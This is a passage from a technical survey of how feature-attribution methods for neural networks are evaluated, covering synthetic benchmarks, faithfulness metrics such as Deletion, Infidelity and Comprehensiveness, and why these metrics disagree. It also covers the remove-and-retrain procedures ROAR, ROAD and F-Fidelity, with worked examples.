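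A model may also need only part of a motif to predict correctly. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) points out that in a popular benchmark with a house-shaped motif, smaller motifs also lead to the correct prediction. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) notes that in some existing datasets, trivial baselines such as picking a random node or edge can recover the planted answer. A high score on such a dataset is no evidence that a method used the network at all.

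Careful design reduces these problems. *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* proposes new tests, including one that uses a simulated infection. The network has to tell how many steps a node is from an infected one, so the path between them is the planted explanation. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) reuses this test but considers only nodes with a single correct path, because if there were two, the network could follow either. *GInX-Eval* checks the planted answer itself by removing edges and retraining the network to see whether the supposed ground truth carries information that the network needs.

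### Do the results carry over?

Even if a network does use the planted feature, a method that explains it well may do badly on an ordinary network. Lee and colleagues concede that results on hand-built networks may not represent real-world performance, and some of their results support this concern. In a task where some features cancel the effect of others, Integrated Gradients had an error of 0.175 on the hand-built network, while Shapley sampling had an error of 0.055. On networks trained on the same data, their errors were nearly equal, at 0.060 and 0.068.

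Lee and colleagues suspect that the hand-built network exaggerates a weakness of gradient methods. A conflict between features drives its gradients to zero, whereas a trained network probably spreads the conflict over many units. But the trained networks were imperfect, so it is less certain that the planted answers were right for them.

Amara and colleagues found a sharper reversal for graphs in *GraphFramEx*. Personalised PageRank performed best on synthetic benchmarks, but gradient methods did better on tasks with complex graph structure. Personalised PageRank ranks nodes by how well connected they are to a chosen node. It does not use the neural network, so it cannot explain the model's decisions, yet anyone relying on the synthetic results alone would have chosen it. Some benchmarks, including LATEC, leave out synthetic ground truth.

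Lee and colleagues defend their approach by arguing that only synthetic models are guaranteed to behave as expected, and that the behaviours they test, such as interactions between features, also occur in real applications. I think this justifies relying on failures in these tests more than on successes. A method that passes an easy test may still fail on a large network, but one that fails it cannot be reliable in general. A failure counts only if the network uses the planted feature and the method is meant to measure the same kind of contribution, and even then it doesn't show how often the method goes wrong in practice. The DeepLIFT fault meets both conditions. Because it was in the library's code rather than the test network, it could affect anyone who used the default settings to explain a classifier's probabilities.

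## How do faithfulness metrics work, and why do they disagree?

Few networks are built with a known correct attribution, so evaluators usually test an attribution against the network's own behaviour. They change the input, run the network again, and check whether the output responds as the attribution implies. Ten of LATEC's eleven faithfulness metrics work this way. The ten differ in which features they change and in what counts as a good response, and these differences can reverse a ranking of attribution methods.

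In the formulas below, f(x) is the output being explained, such as the class score for "runway", and a_j is the attribution of feature j. For a set of features S, f(x without S) is the output after the evaluator replaces the features in S with baseline values, and f(only S) is the output after the evaluator replaces all features except those in S. The worked examples reuse the earlier function, f = max(x1, x2) + 0.5·x3, at the input (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of 0.

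### Removing features in order

Six of LATEC's metrics begin by ranking the features from the highest attribution to the lowest. Let S_k be the first k features in that order and L the number of steps. The deletion metric from the runway example comes from *RISE* (2018). The area under its curve is roughly the average output:

Deletion = average of f(x without S_k) over k = 0, 1, …, L

As before, a lower score is better. Insertion, from the same paper, starts with a blurred picture and restores the pixels in the same order:

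Insertion = average of f(only S_k) over k = 0, 1, …, L

Here a high score is good, because the output should recover early.

Pixel Flipping works like Deletion. Region Perturbation, from *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015), removes whole blocks, 9 by 9 pixels in its main experiments, and fills them with random values. Its score is the average of f(x) − f(x without S_k). If both metrics removed the same regions in the same way, this would equal f(x) minus the Deletion score, and they would rank explanations identically, since f(x) is the same for every explanation of a picture. But Deletion removes pixels rather than blocks and turns them black. IROF (Iterative Removal of Features) divides the picture into segments of similar pixels, then removes the segments in order of their average attribution.

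These metrics use only the order of the attributions, so multiplying every attribution by ten does not change the scores. For the max function, x1 and x2 are interchangeable, which leaves three different orders to compare. The area in the table is the plain average of the four outputs.

| Order | Outputs during removal | Deletion (lower is better) | Outputs during restoration | Insertion (higher is better) |
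|---|---|---|---|---|
| x3, x1, x2 | 1.5, 1, 1, 0 | 0.875 | 0, 0.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 0.875 |
| x1, x2, x3 | 1.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.875 | 0, 1, 1, 1.5 | 0.875 |
| x1, x3, x2 | 1.5, 1.5, 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.5 | 1 |

The last order is the worst under Deletion and the best under Insertion. It is also the order that Integrated Gradients gave when x1 was slightly larger than x2. Removing x1 first does not change the output, because x2 keeps the maximum at 1, but restoring x1 and then x3 recovers the full output in two steps. The first two orders tie under Deletion only because the curves run to the end. After one removal, the output is 1 for the first order and 1.5 for the second, so an evaluator who stopped there would prefer the first. An evaluator who looked only at the output after the second removal would prefer the second order, because its output is then 0.5 and the first order's is 1.

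Similar reversals occur with real pictures. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) scored several methods on photographs from ImageNet. LRP and DeepLIFT had the best Deletion score, 0.014, where lower is better, but scored only 0.28 on Insertion. The RISE method, which covers random parts of the picture and records the effect, had the best Insertion score, 0.50, but its Deletion score was 0.044, about three times as high as LRP's. Another method, XRAI, did better than LRP on Insertion (0.40 versus 0.28) and worse on Deletion (0.086 versus 0.014).

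An evaluator could try to combine the two metrics. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* also removes regions in reverse order, starting with the least relevant, and measures the gap between the two curves. Removing the least relevant features first leaves the same features in place as restoring the most relevant ones first, so if both use the same baseline value, the gap is the Insertion score minus the Deletion score. For the max function, this gap is 0 for all three orders, so the combined metric avoids the conflict only by scoring them equally. The same paper notes that the gap depends on the quality of the heatmap, the quality of the classifier, and how well the replacement removes information without adding false structure. A small gap could therefore come from a poor classifier or a poor replacement as well as from a poor heatmap.

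### Comparing attributions with changes in output

A second family of metrics uses the attributions' values and not just their order. Faithfulness Correlation picks random sets of n features, removes each set, and compares the fall in output with the sum of the attributions in the set:

Faithfulness Correlation = correlation, over random sets S of size n, between f(x) − f(x without S) and the sum of a_j for j in S

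Faithfulness Estimate uses single features or small batches instead of random sets. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) chose it as well suited to classifying tabular data. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a score near −1 means that removing the features with the highest attributions changed the output least, or raised it.

Monotonicity Correlation gives each feature random values, measures how much the output changes, and computes a rank correlation between these changes and the absolute values of the attributions. Using absolute values matters when a feature lowers the class score. If a patch of forest strongly lowers the score for "runway" and an attribution method correctly gives it a large negative value, Monotonicity Correlation ranks the patch among the most important features, but Pixel Flipping removes it last.

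A correlation shows whether larger attributions go with larger changes, but not whether the attributions have the right size. Infidelity tests the size as well. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it as an expected squared error:

Infidelity = average, over random changes I, of (I·a − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

I lists the amount to subtract from each feature. I·a multiplies each amount by that feature's attribution and adds up the results to give the predicted change in output. The square brackets contain the actual change. In the running example, removing a feature means subtracting 1 from it, so the predicted change is the sum of the removed features' attributions. If the evaluator removes x1 and x3, the Shapley values predict a fall of 1, the output falls by 0.5, and the squared error is 0.25. The metric averages these squared errors,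 and a lower average is better.

The table applies Faithfulness Correlation and infidelity to the three attributions that the earlier definitions of contribution gave for this input.

| Attribution | Correlation, one feature removed | Correlation, two removed | Infidelity, one removed | Infidelity, two removed | Infidelity, all three removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal (0, 0, 0.5) | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |
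| Addition (1, 1, 0.5) | −1 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | undefined | undefined | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0 |

Changing the set size from one to two turns the best possible correlation into the worst, because x1 and x2 matter only together. The correlation has to be extreme here because there are only three sets and two distinct values. A real picture would give less extreme correlations, but the same kind of interaction can still reverse them. The Shapley values get no score because they are all equal, and a correlation requires variation.

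The two metrics also disagree when they make the same changes to the input. With two features removed, the addition attribution has a perfect correlation and the worst infidelity. It predicts falls of 2, 1.5 and 1.5 where the real falls are 1, 0.5 and 0.5. Each prediction is too high by 1, which doesn't affect the correlation but increases the squared error. This could matter for methods whose numbers are not in units of the output, such as raw attention weights. These weights can correlate with changes in a class score, but there is no reason for them to add up to those changes.

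Yeh and colleagues derive the attribution that minimizes infidelity for a given kind of change to the input. If the changes remove one feature at a time, the best attribution corresponds to single-feature Occlusion. If they alter one feature by a vanishingly small amount, it is the gradient. Removing random groups of features, with particular weights on the group sizes, gives Shapley values, and removing everything at once makes every complete attribution equally good. The kind of change an evaluator chooses therefore largely determines which method scores best.

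Yeh and colleagues regard this as a strength, since one formula covers many existing methods and can generate new ones. They argue that removing scattered pixels from an image means little, because the neighbouring pixels still carry the information, so they remove square patches instead. Their new explanations outperformed existing ones in their tests. Where the test is infidelity itself, this is weak evidence of greater faithfulness, because explanations designed to minimise infidelity have an advantage on that test. They also ran experiments with people, but people's judgements are better evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness. They accept that infidelity may not capture everything people want from an explanation.

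### Enough to predict, or needed to predict?

Some explanations, such as rationales in language processing, simply select a set of features. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, score a rationale R in two ways:

Sufficiency = f(x) − f(only R)

Comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

Here f is the probability of the class the model originally predicted. Confusingly, a low sufficiency score is good, because the rationale alone nearly reproduces the original probability. A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means the prediction depended on the rationale. Either score is negative if changing the input makes the model more confident in that class.

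Now suppose an explanation of the max function may select only one feature. The arithmetic is the same, although the output is no longer a probability.

| Selected feature | Output with only this feature | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Output without this feature | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| x3 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

x1 is the better explanation by sufficiency, but x3 is better by comprehensiveness. The outputs in the table are exact, so noise or computing error can't explain the disagreement. Keeping only x1 preserves most of the output, but x1 isn't necessary because x2 can replace it. Removing x3 lowers the output by 0.5, although x3 alone produces little.

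Selecting two features doesn't resolve the conflict. The pair x1 and x3 has a perfect sufficiency of 0 and a comprehensiveness of 0.5, while the pair x1 and x2 scores 0.5 and 1, which is worse on sufficiency but better on comprehensiveness. Treating x1 and x2 as a single feature resolves the conflict, because the combined feature scores better than x3 on both metrics. The conflict can't arise in a linear model if both metrics use the same baseline. The contributions of R and the remaining features then add up to a fixed total, so a set with worse sufficiency also has worse comprehensiveness.

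DeYoung and colleagues score ordinary attributions by turning the words with the highest values into a rationale. They select as many words as the average human-marked rationale contains in that dataset. They also offer a version that averages over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, which makes comprehensiveness very similar to Region Perturbation.

Using this averaged version, they compared attention weights, gradients and LIME. Gradients had better comprehensiveness than attention on all seven datasets, but attention had better sufficiency on five of them, by only 0.009 to 0.015. The two metrics agreed on the best method for every dataset, which was LIME for six and gradients for the seventh. So at least among these three methods, the metrics mostly disagreed when two methods had similar scores. In some of those cases, neither method did well. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset,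 gradients had worse sufficiency than randomly assigned importance (0.136 versus 0.122, where lower is better).

LATEC also has a metric named Sufficiency, which comes from a 2022 paper by Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz. It looks at other inputs whose explanations are similar to the one being scored and measures how often the model gives them the same label, without removing any features. If several pictures have nearly the same saliency map but the classifier labels some of them runways and others forests, the score is low. An explanation method could score very well by returning one fixed map for each predicted class, even if those maps had nothing to do with the pixels the model used. Sufficiency results from different studies may therefore not be comparable.

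### Different quantities or poor measurements?

Shanklin and colleagues formally define reversals like these. Two metrics are *rank-non-equivalent* if, for some model and input, they rank two explanations of the same output in opposite orders. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness meet this definition because they rank x1 and x3 in opposite orders in the table above.

Their own proof also includes infidelity. It uses a model with four on/off features and an output of 20 when all are on, and it compares three attributions:

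- (12, 3, 2, 1) matches the fall in output when each feature is removed alone, so its infidelity is 0, against 25.5 and 28 for the other two.
- (2, 4, 3, 1) has the best sufficiency, because its top two features alone give an output of 7. The top two features of the others give 1 and 6.
- (2, 1, 4, 3) has the best comprehensiveness, because removing its top two features leaves an output of 1. The others leave 6 and 5.

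Each attribution ranks higher on one of the metrics. Turning a feature on never lowers this model's output, so the reversals do not depend on features that work against each other. However, one example is enough to make two metrics rank-non-equivalent, even if they agree about almost every real network, so the definition doesn't establish how often metrics will disagree in practice.

Shanklin and colleagues compare metrics by breaking each into three components: which comparisons the evaluator makes, what counts as a favourable response from the model, and how the evaluator combines the results into one score. Comprehensiveness uses one comparison, between the original input and the input without the rationale. A larger fall in output is more favourable, and there is nothing to combine. Infidelity uses many comparisons, one for each random change to the input. A smaller squared difference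 between the predicted and real change in output is more favourable, and the evaluator averages these differences.

Describing metrics by these three components makes it easier to see where two of them differ. Region Perturbation and comprehensiveness treat the same response as favourable, but Region Perturbation makes more comparisons, at many set sizes. Faithfulness Correlation and infidelity can use the same comparisons but assess and combine them differently, which is why the addition attribution ranked first on one and last on the other. Shanklin and colleagues rebuild eight metrics from the three components and show that each rebuilt version ranks explanations exactly as the original does. They leave out metrics such as ROAR, which retrains the model, because the components apply only to a fixed model.

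Shanklin and colleagues argue that the metrics differ because researchers share an idea of faithfulness but fill in its details differently. They also consider two other possible reasons, that researchers have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, or that they are trying to measure the same quantity with different amounts of error. All eight metrics judge an explanation by the model's outputs, but an explanation can be interpreted as different claims about those outputs. For the max function, highlighting x1 could mean that the output depends on x1, which is false, or that x1 is enough for most of the output, which is true.

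The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Two runs of Faithfulness Correlation on the same picture may give different scores because they sample different sets of pixels. This is measurement error, and sampling more sets will reduce it. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness disagree on the max function even though every output is already known, so more sampling cannot reconcile them. Averaging the two would not cancel an error either, and would produce a score that measures neither property.

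Some cases are less clear, and Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether they involve an error or a different question. Suppose an evaluator covers pixels with black. If the evaluator wants to know what the network would do without the information in those pixels, black is an imperfect substitute, and any distortion it causes is an error. But the choice of black is part of the question if the evaluator wants to compare the picture with that particular alternative.

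Their argument does seem to establish that the formulas define different quantities, but an evaluator can still choose the wrong one. A developer who wants to know whether a classifier could do without a watermark needs something like comprehensiveness. Sufficiency would be the wrong metric for that purpose, however accurately it was measured. Shanklin and colleagues would probably agree, since they advise asking which metric fits the explanation's use. For evaluators with no single use in mind, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of attribution methods, recommends applying several diverse metrics and reporting where they disagree.

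### Disagreement on real data

In *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023) asked whether different metrics would lead a user of tabular data to the same explanation. They trained a linear model and a small neural network on each of five datasets, one synthetic and four public. They then ran three explanation methods (Integrated Gradients, Kernel SHAP and Deep SHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks) with four kinds of baseline each. Adding a set of random explanations made 13 candidates to rank for each neural network.

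They compared three metrics. The first, PGI, short for Prediction Gap on Important feature perturbation, adds random noise to the k features with the highest attributions and averages the absolute change in output:

PGI = average of |f(x) − f(x with noise added to S_k)|

The second, ablation, disturbs features in order of importance across the whole dataset and measures how quickly the model's performance declines. The third, bottleneck distance, compares the overall shape of one method's explanations with the shapes of the others, without changing the input. It gives the best score to the method most similar to the rest.

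Barr and colleagues first tested the metrics on explanations whose correct ranking they knew. For a logistic regression on the synthetic data, they took each feature's value times its coefficient as the correct explanation. They then shuffled these explanations between rows for a growing share of the dataset. A good metric's scores should get steadily worse as that share grows, but only ablation's did. Bottleneck distance barely changed until they had shuffled more than half of the rows, and PGI did not follow the expected order.

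PGI may have failed partly because it measures a different quantity from the one Barr and colleagues took as correct. Adding noise to a feature changes the log-odds of a logistic regression by the noise times the coefficient, whatever the feature's value. Barr and colleagues defined the correct attribution as the value times the coefficient, so a feature with a large value and a small coefficient could deserve a high attribution and still contribute very little to PGI. Their experiment shows that PGI is a poor test of value times coefficient, but it provides less evidence about whether PGI works as a test of sensitivity to noise.

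Barr and colleagues report "little consensus" among the rankings across all five datasets, but the metrics agreed more about the top places. PGI and ablation chose the same top three explanations, in the same order, on every dataset, though they differed lower down the rankings. Only bottleneck distance chose differently at the top, so much of the disagreement there comes from a metric that measures conformity with other methods. Barr and colleagues point out that bottleneck distance has no built-in definition of a good explanation, so it would probably select a bad one if most candidates were bad.

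Faithfulness tests also disagree about the explanations that language models write in ordinary sentences. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two pass-or-fail tests of faithfulness to such explanations. On ECQA, a set of commonsense questions, the tests gave opposite results for 36% to 54% of the explanations, depending on the model. The average was 48%, close to the 50% expected from two tosses of a fair coin. These tests do not score attributions, so the figure can't be applied to the metrics above, but it suggests that disagreement isn't limited to saliency maps.

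A single metric can rank the same explanations differently when its settings change. Barr and colleagues used PGI to compare baselines for Integrated Gradients on a spam dataset with 57 features. When they perturbed up to 11 features, the best baseline was a set of examples from the opposite class. From 12 to 41 features it was a sample of the training data, and beyond that it was the median of each feature. They know of no theoretical reason to choose one number of features over another.

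PGI's results also depended on the kind of noise. With Gaussian noise, it ranked random explanations above those that used the median baseline, and the order of the baselines was quite different when Barr and colleagues drew the replacement values from the data instead. Ablation worked poorly on categorical features, which software often splits into several yes/no columns, one for each possible value. Disturbing these columns separately can produce a person with two occupations or none, and the training data contains no such person. When Barr and colleagues disturbed the columns this way, the model's performance sometimes rose where it should have fallen. The curves improved once they treated each set of columns as one feature.

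## What goes wrong when features are removed from an input?

Barr and colleagues got different rankings from PGI when they changed the kind of noise they added to features. The replacement also matters for images. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) used a network that classifies CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, with 84.5% accuracy. They removed from each picture the half of the pixels that a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients ranked highest. Accuracy fell to 15% when they filled the gaps with the mean colour, to 46% when they estimated the missing values from neighbouring pixels, and to 67% when a generative network produced them. They removed the same pixels each time, so the differences come from the replacements.

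If an evaluator blackens the runway in an aerial photograph, the model's score for "runway" may fall because the evidence is gone. It may also fall because the altered photograph is an *out-of-distribution input*, one unlike those the model was trained on, which had no black speckles.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy a network loses because altered images are unfamiliar to it. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour, a trained network's accuracy dropped from 76.68% to 0.5%. Networks they trained from scratch on such images reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore still held most of the useful information, and the first network failed mainly because it had not learned to use images in that form.

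### How the baseline value picks a winner

Suppose a linear model adds the brightness of two pixels, where 0 is black and 1 is white. The first pixel has a brightness of 0.9 and the second 0.6, so the output is 1.5. Blurring the picture changes the first pixel only to 0.8 because it lies in a bright area, but changes the second to 0.1 because it lies in a dark area.

With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives (0.9, 0.6) and ranks the first pixel higher. With the blurred picture as the baseline, it gives (0.1, 0.5) and ranks the second pixel higher. The table shows the output after an evaluator removes each explanation's highest-ranked pixel, so a lower output is better.

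| Replacement used by the metric | Explanation with black baseline | Explanation with blurred baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Mean grey (0.5) | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Blur | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Random brightness, on average | 1.1 | 1.4 |

Both explanations are exact for their own baseline, and each scores better when the metric uses that baseline. This always happens in a linear model, because a feature's contribution relative to a baseline equals the fall in output when the metric replaces the feature with that baseline. It isn't guaranteed in deep networks, but a method may still score better if it shares its baseline with the metric. Random replacement adds the problem that the result can depend on the draw. If the brightness is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, about a quarter of single draws reverse the result in the last row.

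Rong and colleagues found that the ranking of attribution methods can depend strongly on what replaces the removed pixels. They ranked eight methods on CIFAR-10 by removing the most important pixels first, without retraining the network. The rankings under mean-colour filling and generated filling had a correlation of 0.14, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. When the pixels were filled from their neighbours, the ranking had a correlation of 0.78 with the one under generated filling and 0.43 with the one under mean-colour filling.

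### ROAR: training a new network on what is left

Hooker and colleagues proposed to make the altered pictures familiar by training on them. Their procedure, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), has four steps:

1. Compute an attribution for every training and test picture, using the original network.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels in each picture with the mean colour.
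3. Train a new network of the same design on the altered training pictures, starting from random weights.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures. The lower the accuracy, the better the attribution method.

They repeated the training five times for each method and each share of pixels removed, and averaged the results. They also ran two controls that ignore the network, a random ranking of the pixels and a Sobel filter, which detects edges. An attribution method should at least beat these controls. The datasets were ImageNet, Food 101 (dishes) and Birdsnap (bird species). The table gives accuracies with 90% of the pixels removed.

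| Ranking of the pixels | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 76.68% | 84.54% | 66.65% |
| Random | 63.53% | 68.37% | 38.12% |
| Sobel filter | 65.94% | 69.58% | 44.33% |
| Vanilla Gradient | 66.75% | 78.36% | 56.08% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20% | 80.87% | 60.30% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, on gradients | 11.09% | 8.34% | 12.40% |
| VarGrad, on gradients | 10.41% | 15.69% | 9.23% |

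Vanilla Gradient and Integrated Gradients did worse than random guessing on all three datasets. SmoothGrad was no better than random. Two of its variants, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of the noisy gradient maps, and VarGrad takes their variance.

The simple methods did poorly partly because the evaluators ranked pixels by signed attribution, which put pixels that strongly lowered the class score last. When the evaluators squared the attributions first, the simple methods slightly outperformed the random ranking. Combining noisy copies produced large gains in this evaluation, but Klein and colleagues found no substantial improvement in faithfulness when they tested SmoothGrad and VarGrad in LATEC.

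### The new network may use something else

ROAR computes attributions for one network and scores them with another, which it trains after removing the features marked as important. Suppose a classifier recognises horses entirely by a watermark in the corner of the picture, and a saliency map correctly marks the watermark. ROAR removes the watermark, and the new network learns to recognise the horses themselves. Accuracy hardly falls, so the correct map gets a bad score. The same can happen whenever two features carry the same information and the original network used only one.

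Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the change of network and the problem of redundant features. They argue that a fall in accuracy still makes it very likely that the removed pixels were informative to the original network. If accuracy does not fall, the pixels may have been useless or redundant. Hooker and colleagues remove pixels in several stages because accuracy should drop sharply once the last redundant copy is gone.

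An experiment with artificial data, in which only 4 of 16 features depended on the label, illustrates the need for retraining. The worst possible ranking lists the other 12 features as the most important, so they are removed first. Without retraining, accuracy fell soon after the removals began, which made this ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until all 12 had been removed.

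I think this example supports the objection to ROAR as much as the case for it. All 16 features share a strong noise term, so the original model can use 12 of them to cancel the noise in the other four. Those 12 are suppressor variables, like the background pixel that corrected for lighting. Removing them damages the original model because it uses them. A retrained model can manage without them, so ROAR measures whether the information is needed for the task rather than whether the original model relied on it.

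The retraining also takes a lot of computation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five removal levels, with three repeats each, which required 120 training runs. For this reason, it ran ROAR on CIFAR-10 and left out ImageNet.

### ROAD: hiding the shape of the hole

Retraining can also let the network infer the class from which pixels were removed. Rong and colleagues imagine a task of classifying pictures by whether an object is on the left or the right. A good explanation marks the object, which ROAR then replaces with a uniform colour. The new network can tell the class from the position of the coloured patch, so accuracy does not fall and the explanation looks useless.

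They describe this leak with mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. Let C be the class, M the mask showing which pixels the evaluator removed, and x′ the altered picture. Then:

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side of the equation is the class information in the altered picture, which limits the accuracy a new network can reach. An evaluator wants to measure the first term on the right, which is the class information the altered picture adds once the mask is known. The second term is the class information in the mask. The third, which is subtracted, is the class information the mask still adds once the altered picture is known. If the two sides in the example are equally common, the mask carries 1 bit about the class. With a visible hole, the right side of the equation is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, enough for perfect accuracy.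 If the filling hid the hole completely and the background were uninformative, it would be 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

To see whether this happens with ordinary pictures, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, without pixel values. On CIFAR-10, the network reached nearly 80% accuracy with masks from the smoothed version of Integrated Gradients, compared with about 85% for whole pictures.

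A leak keeps accuracy high, which lowers a method's score when the evaluator removes the most important pixels first and raises it when the evaluator removes the least important first. This fits the results for smoothed Integrated Gradients, which ranked last among the study's four variants of Integrated Gradients in one order and first in the other.

Their alternative, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of the surrounding pixels. Each of the four direct neighbours gets a weight of 1/6, and each of the four diagonal ones gets 1/12. If the direct neighbours are all 120 and the diagonal ones all 90, the missing pixel becomes 80 + 30 = 110. Where neighbours are missing too, the software solves for all the missing values together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network cannot detect the filled pixels by their exact relation to the others.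 Rong and colleagues call this noisy linear imputation. A small network that could detect almost every pixel filled with the mean colour was much worse at detecting pixels filled this way.

ROAD also skips the retraining. Evaluating one explanation method on CIFAR-10 took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR. With the new way of filling in removed pixels, the rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least important were removed first.

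The table shows how closely the results from the two removal orders agreed for the eight methods. The results for Food-101 and for generated filling come from the appendix.

| Dataset and procedure | Mean colour | Noisy linear imputation | Generated pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 | −0.07 |
| Food-101, with retraining | −0.26 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
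| Food-101, without retraining | 0.32 | −0.03 | −0.44 |

On CIFAR-10, the new filling raised agreement between the two orders from none to moderate. Rong and colleagues suggest that leakage may have caused much of the original conflict. I doubt that leakage is the whole explanation, because the generated pixels hid the mask best and yet produced much less agreement. On Food-101, ROAD itself, which does not retrain, showed no agreement between the two orders, and filling with the mean colour did better. The methods' curves lay close together on that dataset, so small differences could change the ranking. Rong and colleagues also argue that perfect agreement might not be desirable, since a method may be better at identifying irrelevant pixels than important ones.

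Later users have sometimes drawn stronger conclusions from this result. *H-Sets* (2026), which presents a method for finding groups of interacting pixels, chose ROAD because Insertion and Deletion introduce artefacts and ROAR takes a lot of computation. It tests only the order that removes the most important pixels first, on the grounds that both orders give the same results. Correlations of 0.58 on one dataset and −0.03 on another do not justify using only one order.

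### Smoother maps get better scores

ROAR and ROAD results both depend on the shape of the removed region. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023, revised for a 2026 workshop) compared two ways of removing pixels without using any information about the network. On bird photographs, a retrained network had 71% accuracy when a random half of the pixels was removed, but only 28% when a single random rectangle of the same size was removed. This fits Yeh and colleagues' reason for removing square patches instead of scattered pixels.

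A method could therefore improve its score by producing smoother maps. Song and colleagues tested this by blurring attribution maps without access to the picture or the network, so the blurring could not add information about the network. It still improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the average ROAD score in 78 of 81, although some of the improvements were small. Results for Grad-CAM, whose maps are already coarse, were inconclusive.

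They also constructed a counterexample to Hooker and colleagues' defence of ROAR. A picture has two pixels, and the first alone determines the label. The original maps show which pixel each model treats as important, which is the first for some models and the second for others. A processing step then replaces every map with the same one, which ranks the first pixel as most important. The processed map contains no information about any model, but it gets a better ROAR score because ROAR now always removes the pixel that determines the label.

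The bias may account for some of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, since Hooker and colleagues observed that these methods remove whole objects. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already raised a similar possibility. It reports that its method scored slightly below Grad-CAM on ROAR, but that the two performed similarly once its maps were smoothed. Song and colleagues recommend publishing a measure of each map's smoothness next to its score, but do not advise against ROAR or ROAD. Their experiments cover only images, so the bias may differ for text or graphs.

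### F-Fidelity: preparing the network once

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) keeps some retraining but makes it independent of the explanations. It fine-tunes a copy of the original network on images with randomly chosen pixels removed, then uses that copy to evaluate every attribution method. Because the pixels were removed at random, the copy cannot have learned to infer the class from the shape of any method's mask.

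The metric also limits how much it removes. Suppose the extra training removed at most 10% of the pixels in a 1,000-pixel picture, and an evaluator wants to remove half of the 400 highest-ranked pixels. Instead of removing 200, the metric removes 100 of the 400 at random and averages the result over several draws. This keeps the altered pictures close to those the copy was trained on.

To validate the metric, Zheng and colleagues needed explanations whose correct order they knew, so they took maps from an established method and added noise in five increasing amounts, assuming that more noise makes an explanation worse. A good metric should rank the six versions from least to most noisy. The table gives the correlation between the metric's ranking and this order when the metric removes important pixels, with signs adjusted so that 1 is perfect and −1 is exactly backwards. "Partial removal"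 is an earlier metric that removes a random share of the important pixels but uses the original network.

| Dataset and starting method | Plain removal | ROAR | Partial removal | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

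ROAR ranked the noisier Grad-CAM maps above the cleaner ones on both datasets, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to leakage and possibly incomplete training. F-Fidelity did best, but partial removal matched it in three of the four cases. F-Fidelity's extra training helped only for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, and the result there was still imperfect. When the metrics kept the important pixels and removed the others, all four recovered the correct order in every case.

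Plain removal was already nearly perfect on two text datasets, apparently because the networks were robust to missing words. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend checking how quickly a network's accuracy falls as random features are removed, and using a simpler metric if it falls slowly.

The validation compares noisier and cleaner versions of the same map, which is probably easier than comparing Grad-CAM with Integrated Gradients. The main tables also leave out ROAD. The copy starts from the original network, but the extra training may teach it to rely on features the original ignored, so a weaker form of the objection to ROAR applies here.

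More recent work changes the input and leaves the network unchanged. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) generates a new version of the input without the content in question. As a check on leakage, it also deletes the same amount of content at random.

### Absent in what sense?

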